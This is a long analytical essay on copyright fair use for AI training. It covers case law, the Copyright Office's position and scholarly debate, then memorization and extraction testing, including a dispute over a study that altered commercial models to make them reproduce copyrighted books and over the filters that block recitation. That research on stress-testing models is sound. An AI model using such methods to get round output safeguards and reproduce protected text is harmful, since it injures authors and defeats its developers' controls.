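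Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued the AI company ROSS Intelligence. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a comment on the first ruling against ROSS, Sag criticized the judge for setting *Sega* and *Connectix* aside as software cases without considering *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* or *Google Books*. Judge Parker had already connected the two lines of cases in 2014, when he listed *Connectix* among ordinary examples of fair use, along with quotations in book reviews and home recordings of television.

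*Fox News v. TVEyes* is a good test of the theory because the defendant's service both searched an archive by computer and let people watch the recordings. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock, kept the recordings for 32 days, and made them searchable by their captions. Its clients, who included journalists, companies and government bodies, paid about $500 a month. They could search for a word and get a list of broadcasts that mentioned it. Clicking on a broadcast played it from 14 seconds before the word for up to ten minutes, and clients could watch as many clips as they liked.

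In *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), Judge Jacobs of the Second Circuit wrote that TVEyes had gone beyond the boundary the court had drawn in Google's case. Most news items are short, so a ten-minute clip probably gave the client everything Fox had to say on a story. TVEyes had restrictions, including contracts that limited clips to internal use and a device meant to stop clients watching consecutive segments, but Fox disputed that they worked. Even effective restrictions could hardly have saved the service, since a single permitted clip was already too much. TVEyes's success also counted against it, because it showed that people would pay for access that Fox could have licensed.

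The theory of non-expressive use predicts this outcome, because searching the captions shows a client where a word occurs, while playing the clip delivers the broadcast itself. The court divided the service at the same point, ordering an injunction against the version with playback but saying that TVEyes could go on offering search alone. This is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because Fox had not challenged the search function on appeal and the court expressly gave no opinion on it.

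Jacobs also held that TVEyes infringed by recording the programmes, at least to the extent that it did so to enable viewing. The same recording could therefore be lawful for one function and unlawful for another. Because the judges looked at each function in turn, the decision supports the US government's view that courts should assess AI training separately from output. But it also means that a copy made at an earlier stage can become unlawful because of what the product lets customers see.

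Some of the rulings do not fit Sag's theory neatly. The majority in Fox News v. TVEyes called playback "somewhat transformative" because it saved clients time, though under Sag's theory playback should get no credit at all. Judge Kaplan agreed with the result but declined to join that part, which he doubted was right. HathiTrust's service for people with print disabilities is a clearer exception. It gives readers the full text of books, and the Second Circuit held it fair even though it found the use not transformative. Google's snippets also show readers some of an author's sentences. A non-expressive purpose is therefore a strong reason for finding fair use in these cases, but a use can be fair without one, and the theory does not settle how much incidental display is too much.

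### What the Supreme Court changed

The Supreme Court has since decided two fair use cases that affect both lines of cases. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it held that Google made fair use of part of the Java programming interface when it copied it into Android, its phone software, so that programmers who knew Java could easily write for Android. The copied code stayed in the finished product, with no restriction on access to it, and there was far more of it than the few bytes Accolade had kept.

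Google v. Oracle concerned software, and Sag accepts that it suggests software may deserve special treatment, so it may help other copiers less than it appears to. He uses it mainly to question the idea of necessity. Google had to copy the Java interface to make its platform familiar to Java programmers, but other phones worked well without it. Whether copying is necessary depends on how broadly one describes the goal, and the same is true of training. A developer may need millions of books to build a model as capable as its rivals', but not to build a language model at all.

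The decision gave clearer help on licensing. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that wants authors' work to circulate widely, cites it for the danger of circular reasoning about markets. If the fee an owner could have charged for the disputed use always counted as harm, the owner would always win the fourth factor. The Second Circuit had similarly counted lost licence fees in the HathiTrust case only if the use replaced the original. TVEyes lost on this point because its clips did replace Fox's broadcasts.

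*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a licensed portrait of Prince, made it harder to justify copying by its new purpose. Courts must now weigh how far the purpose differs from the original's against the commercial character of the use. If the two works have the same or very similar purposes and the use is commercial, the first fair use factor will probably favour the owner, "absent some other justification for copying". This casts doubt on the *TVEyes* majority's view that faster access is transformative, because Fox's viewers and TVEyes's clients both wanted to learn the news. It also casts some doubt on *Connectix*, since Sony and Connectix both sold people a way to play PlayStation games.

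Rightsholders read *Warhol* as a general tightening of fair use. The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, told the judge in the OpenAI litigation that the ruling "significantly" undermines the fair use decisions the company cites, and that *Google Books* and the reverse-engineering cases are distinguishable in any event. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief with the Writers Guild of America West and others, argued that *Warhol* weighs sharply against commercial uses with substantially the same purpose as the original. Law360 reported in *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* that briefs supporting the authors suing Meta relied on *Warhol* more than briefs supporting the company did.

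Libraries and their allies see more continuity. When Google won in 2015, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) thought the ruling had settled that copying a whole work can be transformative. ARL gave weight to Leval's authorship of the opinion because he had coined the term "transformative use" in 1990. Authors Alliance argues that this principle survives *Warhol*. The Court compared the purpose of Goldsmith's photograph with that of the licensed portrait and did not ask whether the parties were in the same business. On that reading, Connectix's copying is still protected, because the company copied Sony's code to learn how it worked, whatever the two companies sold. Authors Alliance also points to cases outside software, including one in which a scholar's complete copy of an unpublished manuscript led to publications containing only factual summaries and short quotations.

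The claim that *Warhol* undermined the older decisions overstates its effect on *Google Books*. Leval had already written in 2015 that a copier must justify the taking, and he found Google's justification in the information it supplied about the books. Appeals courts also still use these precedents. The citation tracker in Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* lists 2026 rulings from the Second and Tenth Circuits that cite the HathiTrust decision as authority.

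*Warhol* makes it harder to assume that copying is justified, and the Second Circuit has since linked justification to keeping the copy from the public. In *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), which Authors Alliance quotes, the court said that copying may be justified when it provides valuable information or a valuable service, but noted that most such cases involved a benefit provided "without allowing public access to the copy". A developer whose model gives users long passages of a book would therefore have trouble under the first factor as well as the third and fourth.

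## Whether what a model learns is unprotected information

Even if a developer could prove that its model reproduces no passage from any book in its training data, the developer would still have to identify what the model learned from the books and show that copyright does not protect it. Accolade could do this by pointing to its engineers' manual, but training produces no such document. Whatever the model learns from a book is stored in its weights, mixed with what it learns from millions of other texts.

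### What could stand in for the specification

Grammar, spelling and facts about the world would certainly be unprotected by copyright. If a model learned only the past perfect tense and the date of Waterloo from a biography of Napoleon, the biographer would have no copyright claim over what it learned.

Word statistics are harder to classify, because with enough context they reproduce the text itself. The Copyright Office explains training with two lines, "There are few people in England" and "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book". Suppose that "There are few" occurs nowhere else in a collection. A table of the words that follow it would give "people" and "sights" a probability of 1/2 each, which is a fact about usage that neither author owns. But after the five words "There are few people in", the table would give "England" a probability of 1. Almost every run of a dozen words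 in a novel occurs only once, so a table with twelve words of context would list only the author's next word at nearly every point. Given the opening words, anyone could copy out nearly the whole novel from the table.

A language model has far too few weights to hold such a table for all its training data. For most contexts it has to combine evidence from many books, and the dispute is about whether the result is unprotected information.

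The developers' best candidate for unprotected information is methods. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says that models learn methods, such as how to write an essay or a computer program, or how to compose a song. American copyright has not covered methods since *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court decision about a book on bookkeeping, and Congress later wrote that rule into the Copyright Act. Lee also cites a federal appeals court's remark that copyright protects "actual expression, not methods of expression".

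A method that a model learns seems a fair equivalent of Accolade's specification, though nobody can write it down separately. But *Baker* let readers use the bookkeeping system they had read about without letting them copy the book to get at it. Lee's principle could therefore leave what is in the weights unprotected without excusing the copies made to train the model.

### The case that training takes expression

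In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, denies that developers take only unprotected material. She points out that training includes no step that separates protected from unprotected elements. The software breaks each work into tokens and processes all of them because, in her view, the purpose is to capture the work's expression for later use. She also argues that, ultimately, "information about a work is the work". For example, a numbered list of every word in *Pride and Prejudice*, with "It" first and "is" second, is information about the novel, but anyone could use it to write out the whole text.

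Nobody separates protected from unprotected material before training. Accolade also copied whole programs without sorting them first, and its engineers did the sorting later, when they decided what to put in the manual. In training, the closest equivalent to that decision is the blending of many works, and no person checks the result.

Her account of what remains in the model is less reliable. She describes each work as stored as word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. But a model has one starting vector for each token in its vocabulary, so the vector for "truth" is the same whichever book the word comes from. The model computes further vectors while it processes a passage, and the computer then discards them. Only the weights persist, so how much of a book remains depends on how training on it changed the weights.

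An experiment that Charlesworth cites bears on whether models store facts as such. Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested models trained on statements of the form "A is B". A model trained on text saying that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel in space could answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" but not who the first woman in space was. A fact is the same in either direction, so a model that can retrieve it in only one has retained something closer to a sentence than to a fact. The result doesn't show that the model kept any author's wording. Charlesworth goes too far when she concludes from such research that models "recite rather than imagine", because current models solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in their training data.

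She uses her account to distinguish the software cases. In *Sega* and *Connectix*, she says, the engineers copied code as an interim step towards learning functional requirements, while an AI model keeps exploiting the expression inside it for as long as it operates. But Accolade also kept using its manual. Continued use matters only if the weights contain protected expression and the manual did not, so her argument assumes what she has to prove.

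Charlesworth also makes an argument that does not depend on what the weights contain. She adopts the scholar Benjamin Sobel's 2017 observation that machine learning can gain value from the way authors express their ideas. The Authors Guild similarly told the Copyright Office that AI companies seek out published books because of their expressive content. Charlesworth also quotes Robert Brauneis, who tests whether a use is non-expressive by asking if it is "indifferent to the expressive choices made by the author". Training fails that test because a different choice of word would produce a different adjustment to the weights.

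Brauneis's test is flawed because Google's book search also fails it. If a novelist writes "glad" instead of "happy", the index changes. Sobel's version works better because it depends on what the machine gains from the author's choices. Google's index uses them to show a searcher where a word occurs, while a language model uses them to write.

### The Copyright Office's position

In a pre-publication report released in May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office agreed with Charlesworth about non-expressive use but not about training as a whole. The report does not bind courts, but a formally published version could carry persuasive weight with judges and Congress, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

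The Office called the argument from non-expressive use "mistaken", partly because of what a model learns. Developers train language models on examples hundreds of thousands of tokens long. From these, the Office said, a model absorbs the meanings and parts of speech of words, and also how writers select and arrange them in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which the Office described as "the essence of linguistic expression". In support, it cited research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who identified mechanisms inside a model that they believe help it write poetry, including some that plan rhymes ahead.

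This reasoning moves too quickly from expression in general to protected expression. Copyright protects the words a particular author chose and their order. It doesn't protect the techniques writers in general use to build a paragraph or prepare a rhyme, and the mechanism that Lindsey's team found is one of those techniques. The Office established that models learn from expression, but not whether copyright protects what they learn.

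The Office's other ground was what people do with the finished model. If they use it to generate expressive content, or if it may reproduce copyrighted expression, the Office thought that nobody could fairly call the training non-expressive. In *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, an essay published on Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the Office had confused training a model with using it to create similar works. It said courts should ask whether the model itself is a new creation with its own purpose.

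The Office answers that *Warhol* requires courts to look past the act of copying to its ultimate goal. The TVEyes decision supports the Office on this point, since the Second Circuit judged the recording of broadcasts by what clients could then do with them. The Foundation's objection is stronger against the Office's label for the training. A model that writes both emails and short stories does not have one ultimate goal, and the Office did not explain why the stories should determine that label.

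The Office did not condemn training, however. It said that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, and contrasted copies of *The Big Sleep* with a model that can translate emails or correct grammar. It saw the degree of transformation as depending on how the developer deploys the model:

- Training is most transformative when the model serves research, or a closed task such as content moderation.
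- Training a music model on recordings so that it can make new recordings for the same listeners is "at best, modestly transformative".
- Training an image model further on pictures from a popular animated series, so that it can draw the characters, is hard to see as transformative at all.

The Office distinguished the software cases from the last example because such training does more than remove a technical barrier to competition. Its conclusion about the music model is less damaging than it sounds, since the Ninth Circuit also called Connectix's product "modestly transformative" and Connectix won.

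The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning. It said that a student cannot copy every book in a library for her education and claim fair use, and that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read. Developers who rely on the comparison still have to justify their copying.

### Sag's and Lee's replies

Sag's defence of training is more conditional than his critics suggest. *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (Sag, 2024) argues that training should generally count as non-expressive use, provided the models do not communicate the original expression in their training data to new audiences. Sag says he aims to outline a framework for judging particular cases, not to establish that generative AI is lawful. He has called memorization "a big deal". In a passage Lee quotes, he concedes that his theory would stop applying if ordinary, foreseeable uses of a model produced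 infringing output, whatever technical steps came in between.

Charlesworth takes Sag to mean that infringement doesn't count unless other people can see it. She replies that no court has adopted such a rule and that the Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Sega* when it held that intermediate copies may infringe regardless of what the end product contains. She is right about that holding, but Sag's claim is about when copying is fair, and the same court found that Accolade's copies were fair use. Their actual disagreement is about whether that finding extends from code to literature.

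Lee would rather not rest the case on the label. He says fair use has never required people to avoid using expression, and a parodist has to copy some of the song she is mocking. The Java code in *Google v. Oracle* was expressive to programmers, because its designers chose easily remembered names, and Google still won. Lee compares the argument over the label to the distinction between studying a program and using it, which the Ninth Circuit dismissed as artificial in *Connectix*.

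The Java example is weak support for copying novels, since the Supreme Court also placed that code further from the core of copyright than most programs. The rest of Lee's argument is sound, but it weakens the analogy with reverse engineering. If training can be fair even when it takes protected expression, a developer no longer needs the premise that the copying was aimed at unprotected material. But the developer also gives up Accolade's best argument, that it took only functional material, and has to win on its purpose and its effect on the market. A parodist who takes protected expression can explain that she needed that particular song to comment on it, but as Charlesworth observes, a model's output rarely comments on any of the works in its training data.

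### Plots, characters and close paraphrase

Copyright covers more than exact wording, so a model could retain protected material without retaining a single sentence. Atari lost to Nintendo even though its engineers had rewritten Nintendo's unlocking program in another programming language. In literature, copyright can likewise protect detailed plots and developed characters, and a close paraphrase can infringe.

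The Copyright Office cites several decisions that show when a summary takes too much. In 1993 the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a book that recounted the plots of the television series *Twin Peaks*. The synopses went far beyond a basic outline, and the court regarded them as essentially abridgements. In 1999 the same court found that a company's abstracts of news articles were not transformative, because most were direct translations that added little or nothing new. In 2017 a New York judge held that abridgements which removed a work's adult themes were not fair use. The Office discusses these cases in connection with chatbots that look up articles and summarize them, but the same limits would apply to a summary that a model produces from its weights.

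Copyright doesn't protect outlines, genres or the common elements of an art form. In 2024 the Second Circuit found that everything Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" shared with Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" was unprotected. Copyright doesn't protect style on its own either, although a court may count it along with other similarities. In 1987 a New York judge held that a Columbia Pictures poster infringed an artist's work, partly because of the "striking stylistic relationship" between the two.

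These rulings limit the claim that models learn only facts from books. The year a novel appeared is a fact, but what its characters do in the twelfth chapter is the novelist's invention, and the novelist's copyright may cover a sufficiently detailed account of it even if every word is new.

The clearest evidence that models retain such material comes from images. In a test published in January 2024, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen gave the image generator Midjourney brief prompts related to commercial films. They reported that it was easy to get many "plagiaristic outputs", including recognizable characters from *The Simpsons*. A popular character appears in thousands of different pictures, so a model can retain the character without memorizing any one picture, and removing duplicate files does not remove the repeated character.

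Sag (2023), in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, notes that memorization is more likely when the training data contains many duplicates of a work, when an image has a unique text description, and when the model is large relative to its training data. He finds that characters make these problems worse and regards them as an especially difficult case for his theory.

Marcus and Southen were looking for failures, so their results do not show how often ordinary users get protected characters. They also tested only images, and it is harder to tell whether two written characters are the same. But the results refute the premise in its most general form, that training extracts only unprotected information. A recognizable cartoon character is much closer to what copyright exists to protect than the few bytes of Sega's code in Accolade's games.

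Non-literal copying in text is also harder to measure and block. A program can count matching words, but someone has to judge whether a new story shares too many events with an old one. Charlesworth similarly argues that output filters have difficulty with close but inexact copies and more difficulty with adaptations.

In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025), Lee accepted that pictures or texts generated in the style of a particular artist may well include protected elements. His remedy is a lawsuit over the output. He compares this to the case of a publisher that planned a guide to the characters, spells and settings of the Harry Potter books. The publisher had a legitimate purpose but lost in court in 2008 because the guide copied too much without quotation marks or credit. It then cleaned up the text and published the book. An AI company can similarly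 restrict what its model shows users, but the protected plots and characters may remain in the weights.

Charlesworth argues that if a model can recognizably imitate an artist's style, it must contain encoded representations of the artist's work, even if the imitation infringes nothing. This doesn't follow, because copyright doesn't protect style on its own. A model that has retained only an artist's preference for long shadows and empty streets has learned the kind of unprotected information that developers say it learns.

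### Whether developers need unlicensed text

Even if what a model learns is unprotected, the developer has to explain why it needed protected works to train the model. Accolade needed Sega's programs because it could not find the console's requirements anywhere else. English grammar can be learned from almost any English text, including books published before 1931, whose American copyrights have expired, and text that authors license for anyone to use. A developer that says its model learned only general features of language will therefore find it harder to explain why it used recent novels.

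Evidence from the authors' lawsuit against Meta suggests that developers want books for more than grammar. Lee told the Senate committee about internal emails in which Meta developers called Library Genesis "essential" to reaching state-of-the-art scores in every category. He also quoted the judge, Vince Chhabria, who explained that books are especially valuable training data because their text is high quality and helps a model work with long passages.

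This supports the developers on necessity, but it also supports the Authors Guild's claim that companies want the quality of the writing. A developer can avoid this difficulty by showing that the books taught the model a general skill, such as keeping track of a long argument, and that free text teaches that skill less well. Evidence that leaving out protected books reduced a model's general ability would favour the developer, while evidence that it reduced only the model's ability to imitate recent fiction would support Charlesworth's position.

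The emails also illustrate that what is necessary depends on the goal. Meta wanted to compete with OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, which it could do more or less successfully. Accolade wanted its games to run on the new console, and without the start-up code they would not run at all.

The best evidence that developers have alternatives is the Cornell image generator trained on openly licensed pictures. The Copyright Office suggested that developers could even train image models on footage from street-view cars, body cameras and security cameras. Because developers prefer stock photography, it inferred that they want their output to have the expressive qualities of the originals. Neither point applies easily to language. A photograph of a street shows what a hand or a car looks like no matter who took it, but someone has to write an explanation of a new medical treatment, and copyright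 usually protects that explanation.

Developers also argue that buying permission is impractical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that finding and paying the owners of millions of works is daunting for the richest companies and impossible for small ones. Sy Damle, a lawyer who represents AI companies, told Congress that any meaningful royalty could bankrupt them or leave only the largest in the market. The Copyright Alliance answered in its brief against Meta that owners already offer licences and Meta could not justify ignoring them.

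The availability of a licence from Sega did not defeat Accolade's defence, but Sega's terms would have let it control who could make compatible games, and copyright did not give it that right. By contrast, a publisher that licenses a book for training is charging for copies of the book.

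## What memorization and extraction mean and how they are measured

The wording of a book is the clearest example of protected material that a model might keep, and researchers can test for it, using many methods they developed to study privacy. Nicholas Carlini, who led some of the first studies showing that models can output their training data word for word, was worried about cases such as a hospital releasing a model trained on patient records. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he is uneasy that lawyers now cite his work as evidence that models do, or do not, infringe copyright. One leaked medical record is a serious breach of privacy, whereas a copyright case depends on how much of a particular work a model holds and what people can get out of it.

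### What the terms mean

A model has memorized a passage if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means. Extraction is the narrower case of getting the model to reproduce the passage in its output. Regurgitation is any output of memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it.

Suppose a model's weights hold the first page of a recent novel. The model has memorized the page even if nobody ever uses the model. If a researcher types the opening sentence and gets the rest of the page back, the researcher has extracted it. If a customer asks for a ghost story and gets the same page, the model has regurgitated it, and the customer may not know that the text comes from a novel.

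Whether the output replaces the novel in the market is a separate question. One page is unlikely to cost the novelist a sale. A model that has memorized nothing might still cost her sales by producing cheap novels for the same readers. Evidence of market substitution concerns what people buy. A test of a model's memory can contribute to that evidence only by showing that users can get enough of the book, cheaply enough, to do without buying a copy.

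Memorization is not a legal category either. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Niva Elkin-Koren and her co-authors warn that the relationship between memorization and copying in law remains ambiguous. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they argue that memorizing a work does not necessarily infringe its copyright, and that infringement does not require memorization. Accolade's printouts of Sega's code illustrate the second point.

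Extraction is good evidence of memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, quote Carlini as saying that when someone extracts a long and distinctive enough piece of training text, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it. But a model may also have memorized passages that nobody manages to extract.

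### The standard test

Researchers usually test for extraction with 100 tokens of training text, about 75 words. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens and let it continue, choosing the model's most probable token at each step. The extraction succeeds if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. This method suits models that simply continue a text, but it is less suited to chatbots, which may comment on a passage instead of continuing it.

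The test gives only a yes or a no, which can mislead. One wrong token in 50 counts as a failure, although the output would read as essentially the same text. Some researchers therefore allow a few differences, such as five tokens in 50. The test also ignores chance. Most products choose at random among the likely tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, so a passage that fails the test may still appear for one customer in ten.

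The probabilistic version of the test deals with chance directly. The probability that a model will write a passage is the product of its token probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the original continuation, given the prompt, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token, given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Training calculates the loss from the same probabilities, so the model is likely to write out a passage with a very low total loss.

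A researcher can calculate this without generating any text, by running the original passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token. The method requires access to those probabilities, so most studies use open-weight models. With a production model, she usually has to send the prompt many times and count how many outputs copy the passage.

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If each has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If p is the probability of the passage, the first exact copy takes 1/p attempts on average, which is fewer than two in the first case and about 194 in the second. The last column below shows the chance of at least one copy in n attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

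| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Expected attempts for one exact copy | Attempts for a 95% chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 194 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 is predicting very well by ordinary standards, but it would almost never reproduce a 50-token passage exactly. To do that reliably, it has to be almost certain of nearly every token. A single unlikely token also makes an exact copy improbable. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01, the probability of the whole passage is about 0.6%, almost the same as if every token had 0.9. The probability of an exact copy therefore doesn't distinguish a model that would usually get all but one token right from a model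 whose errors would be scattered throughout the text.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%, or one exact copy in about 1,000 attempts. They chose this as a cautious scientific threshold and suggested that a court might want a different one, since a work that takes thousands of prompts to reproduce once may pose little practical risk. However, the number of attempts can overstate the difficulty, because it assumes that the user keeps repeating one prompt. The same researchers later found that a more systematic search of the model's likely outputs often recovers a near-exact copy of such a passage on the first try.

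Earlier studies mostly reported the average share of a large sample of training text that a model could reproduce. That average is of little use to a novelist, whose case depends on her own book. Cooper's team therefore tested whole books using a 100-token window, which they moved forward ten characters after each test. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping windows, enough to show which parts of the book a model has memorized.

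### False positives and the 50-token minimum

A model can reproduce the words of a passage without having seen it. Given the start of a common saying or a standard legal notice, it will probably finish it correctly, as would a person. A test that counts this as memorization produces a false positive.

Researchers measure false positives with a negative control, running the same procedure on text the model cannot have memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after training ended. When they asked for only ten tokens, or about seven words, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The rate they attributed to false positives was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction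 would have occurred without any memorization.

With 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. Those false positives came from one supposedly new passage that contained text from the training data. The 50-token test gave better evidence of memorization than the shorter test, although it produced a tenth as many hits.

This is the reason for the 50-token minimum, though the exact number is a convention. The minimum excludes a memorized line of verse or an advertising slogan. Researchers accept this because they regard a false claim of memorization as worse than a missed one. The exclusion matters little for copyright in most cases, since the law seldom protects very short phrases, though a short poem may be an exception.

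Controls for books are harder to find, because a fair comparison needs a similar book that was not in the model's training data. Cooper et al. (2026) paired books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. The control for *The Hunger Games* was Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Meta had trained the model. The new book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data, so the researchers removed the old quotations and used the highest probability left in the new book as the threshold for the old one. Some books have no good control. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so a researcher has to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with recent mysteries by other writers and make a weaker claim.

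A good control also detects text that comes from the prompt. In the simplest case, a researcher tells a chatbot to repeat a paragraph and it does. Cooper and colleagues tested this with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 new ones, and the model repeated both groups equally well. In a subtler method, a computer searches for an odd-looking prompt that makes the model produce a particular sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. This worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about the shots you don't take, but also on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that, because it also succeeds on sentences that weren't in the training data.

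### Memorized text that nobody can get out

The control books also show that a model can memorize text that is practically impossible to extract. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token stretch of the new books was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. If a stretch of an old book has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the model is at least a million times more likely to write it than any stretch of the matching new book. The researchers count that as evidence of memorization, but a user would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to see the text once. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it would take 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at 1,000 attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

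For *The Da Vinci Code*, passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of the book, while passages a user could expect to get word for word within 100,000 attempts covered 12.3%. Cooper's team proposes using the term "extractable memorization" only for passages that are more probable than the control can explain and that someone could produce within a realistic number of attempts.

The 68.5% figure uses a looser definition of memorization than a near-exact copy that someone could reconstruct. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ has an average token probability of about one half, so a person would need roughly one yes-or-no hint per token to rebuild it from the model. Training on the book has clearly changed the weights, but it is debatable whether that change amounts to storing the wording. There is no such doubt at a probability of 60%, where the model writes out the passage unaided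 more often than not.

Extraction can also fail because the tester chose the wrong prompt or because the company blocked the output. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a code for recitation, the title of a book, and the positions where the blocked passage began and ended. A tester who recorded only that no text came back would have concluded that there was nothing to extract.

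A failed extraction therefore does not prove that the text is absent from the weights, and its value as evidence of confinement depends on how hard the testers tried. A developer who reports that its model did not reproduce a book should say how many prompts the testers used, what kinds, and how many times they ran each one.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu's team, which includes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, reported that three commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. In May 2026, Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quoted an earlier version of the findings, which put the highest figure at over 80%. In September, A. Feder Cooper of Yale, lead author of the two measurement studies described above, argued in a critique that the method behind the headline figures was invalid. Cooper wrote it after people involved in copyright suits, or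 considering them, had asked about citing the Liu paper as evidence.

The team altered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tested them on 81 books. They divided each book into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half as many words. They gave a model the summary, asked for a passage in the author's style, and collected 100 attempts. A program then looked for runs of five or more consecutive words that an attempt shared with any part of the book. It discarded stretches of five or more words that were already in the summary. The team's main measure, book memorization coverage, is the share of the book's words inside at least one remaining match.

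If a book has 100,000 words and the matches cover 85,000 of them, its coverage is 85%. The matches may come from thousands of different outputs, in any order, with unrelated text between them, so 85% coverage does not mean that a model wrote out 85% of the book.

#### Five words or fifty tokens

Cooper objected mainly to the five-word minimum. Five words are about seven tokens, and even at ten tokens a quarter of the apparent extractions from OLMo 2 were false. Collecting 100 attempts for every excerpt also gives each short phrase many chances to appear by accident. Cooper pointed out that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to match.

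When Cooper wrote this, the paper did not show how long the matches were. The version dated September 9, 2026 shows their lengths but does not cite the critique. It divides the experiments into two groups. In the larger, of 51 books, average coverage was 48.5%, and 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Matches of 50 words or more contained 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book. In the other, of 30 books, average coverage was 35.2%, and matches of 50 words or more made up well under 1% of an average book.

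Cooper's description fits the typical result in these figures, but not every result. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. The longest unbroken match in the study was more than 460 words. Cooper accepts that a model could not produce even a 200-word match by rearranging a summary. The paper therefore establishes that these models memorized long passages of some books. How much they memorized remains in doubt, especially for books where nearly all the matches are short.

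#### The missing control

Cooper also objected that the team had not tried the procedure on books the models had never seen. The right control would be a novel published after the models were trained, tested with summaries of that novel and the same 100 attempts per excerpt. Any coverage would then be a false positive.

The September version includes two other controls. When the team compared pairs of unrelated books, an average of 0.9% of one book's words fell inside matches with the other. When they compared a book with what the altered models had written from summaries of a different book, the average was 11.1%. Both are well below 48.5% and 35.2%, so chance phrases cannot explain most of the coverage. Still, 11.1% is surprisingly high, since unaltered GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% even when it worked from summaries of the tested books themselves. This suggests that the alteration made the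 models write more like published authors in general, and so match more of their common phrases by accident.

Neither control deals with leakage from the prompt, because neither gives the model a summary of the book it is scored against. Cooper illustrated the problem with an invented sentence from a *Lord of the Rings* story, "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". A competent model expanding a summary that says Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh could easily write the same eight words without having seen the story. The program would count them as memorized, because the summary shares no five-word stretch with them.

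The summaries contained a lot of such material. On average they included 57% of the proper names in the excerpt, and Liu's team had asked for them to follow the order of the original sentences. The team checked whether summaries that overlapped more with their excerpts led to longer matches and found almost no relationship, with every correlation between −0.04 and 0.08. This is useful evidence about the longest match for each excerpt. But Cooper never thought leakage explained the long matches, and the test doesn't measure leakage's effect on the five-to-nine-word matches that make up most of the coverage.

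Testing a novel the model had not seen in training would settle this. A score of about 11% would mean the published averages are mostly sound, while a score of 35% would mean the method alone could have produced the entire average for the smaller group of books.

#### A control that scored 19.4%

The team ran a control in which they altered the models in a different way that they did not expect to bring out memorized text. On Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, unaltered GPT-4o had a coverage of 6.3% and the control version had 19.4%. According to Cooper, the team treated this as almost no extraction. Cooper replied that 19.4% cannot be negligible in a control and also mean, in the main experiment, that a model has memorized nearly a fifth of a book. The September version calls the gain "marginal", which is hard to reconcile with coverage having tripled.

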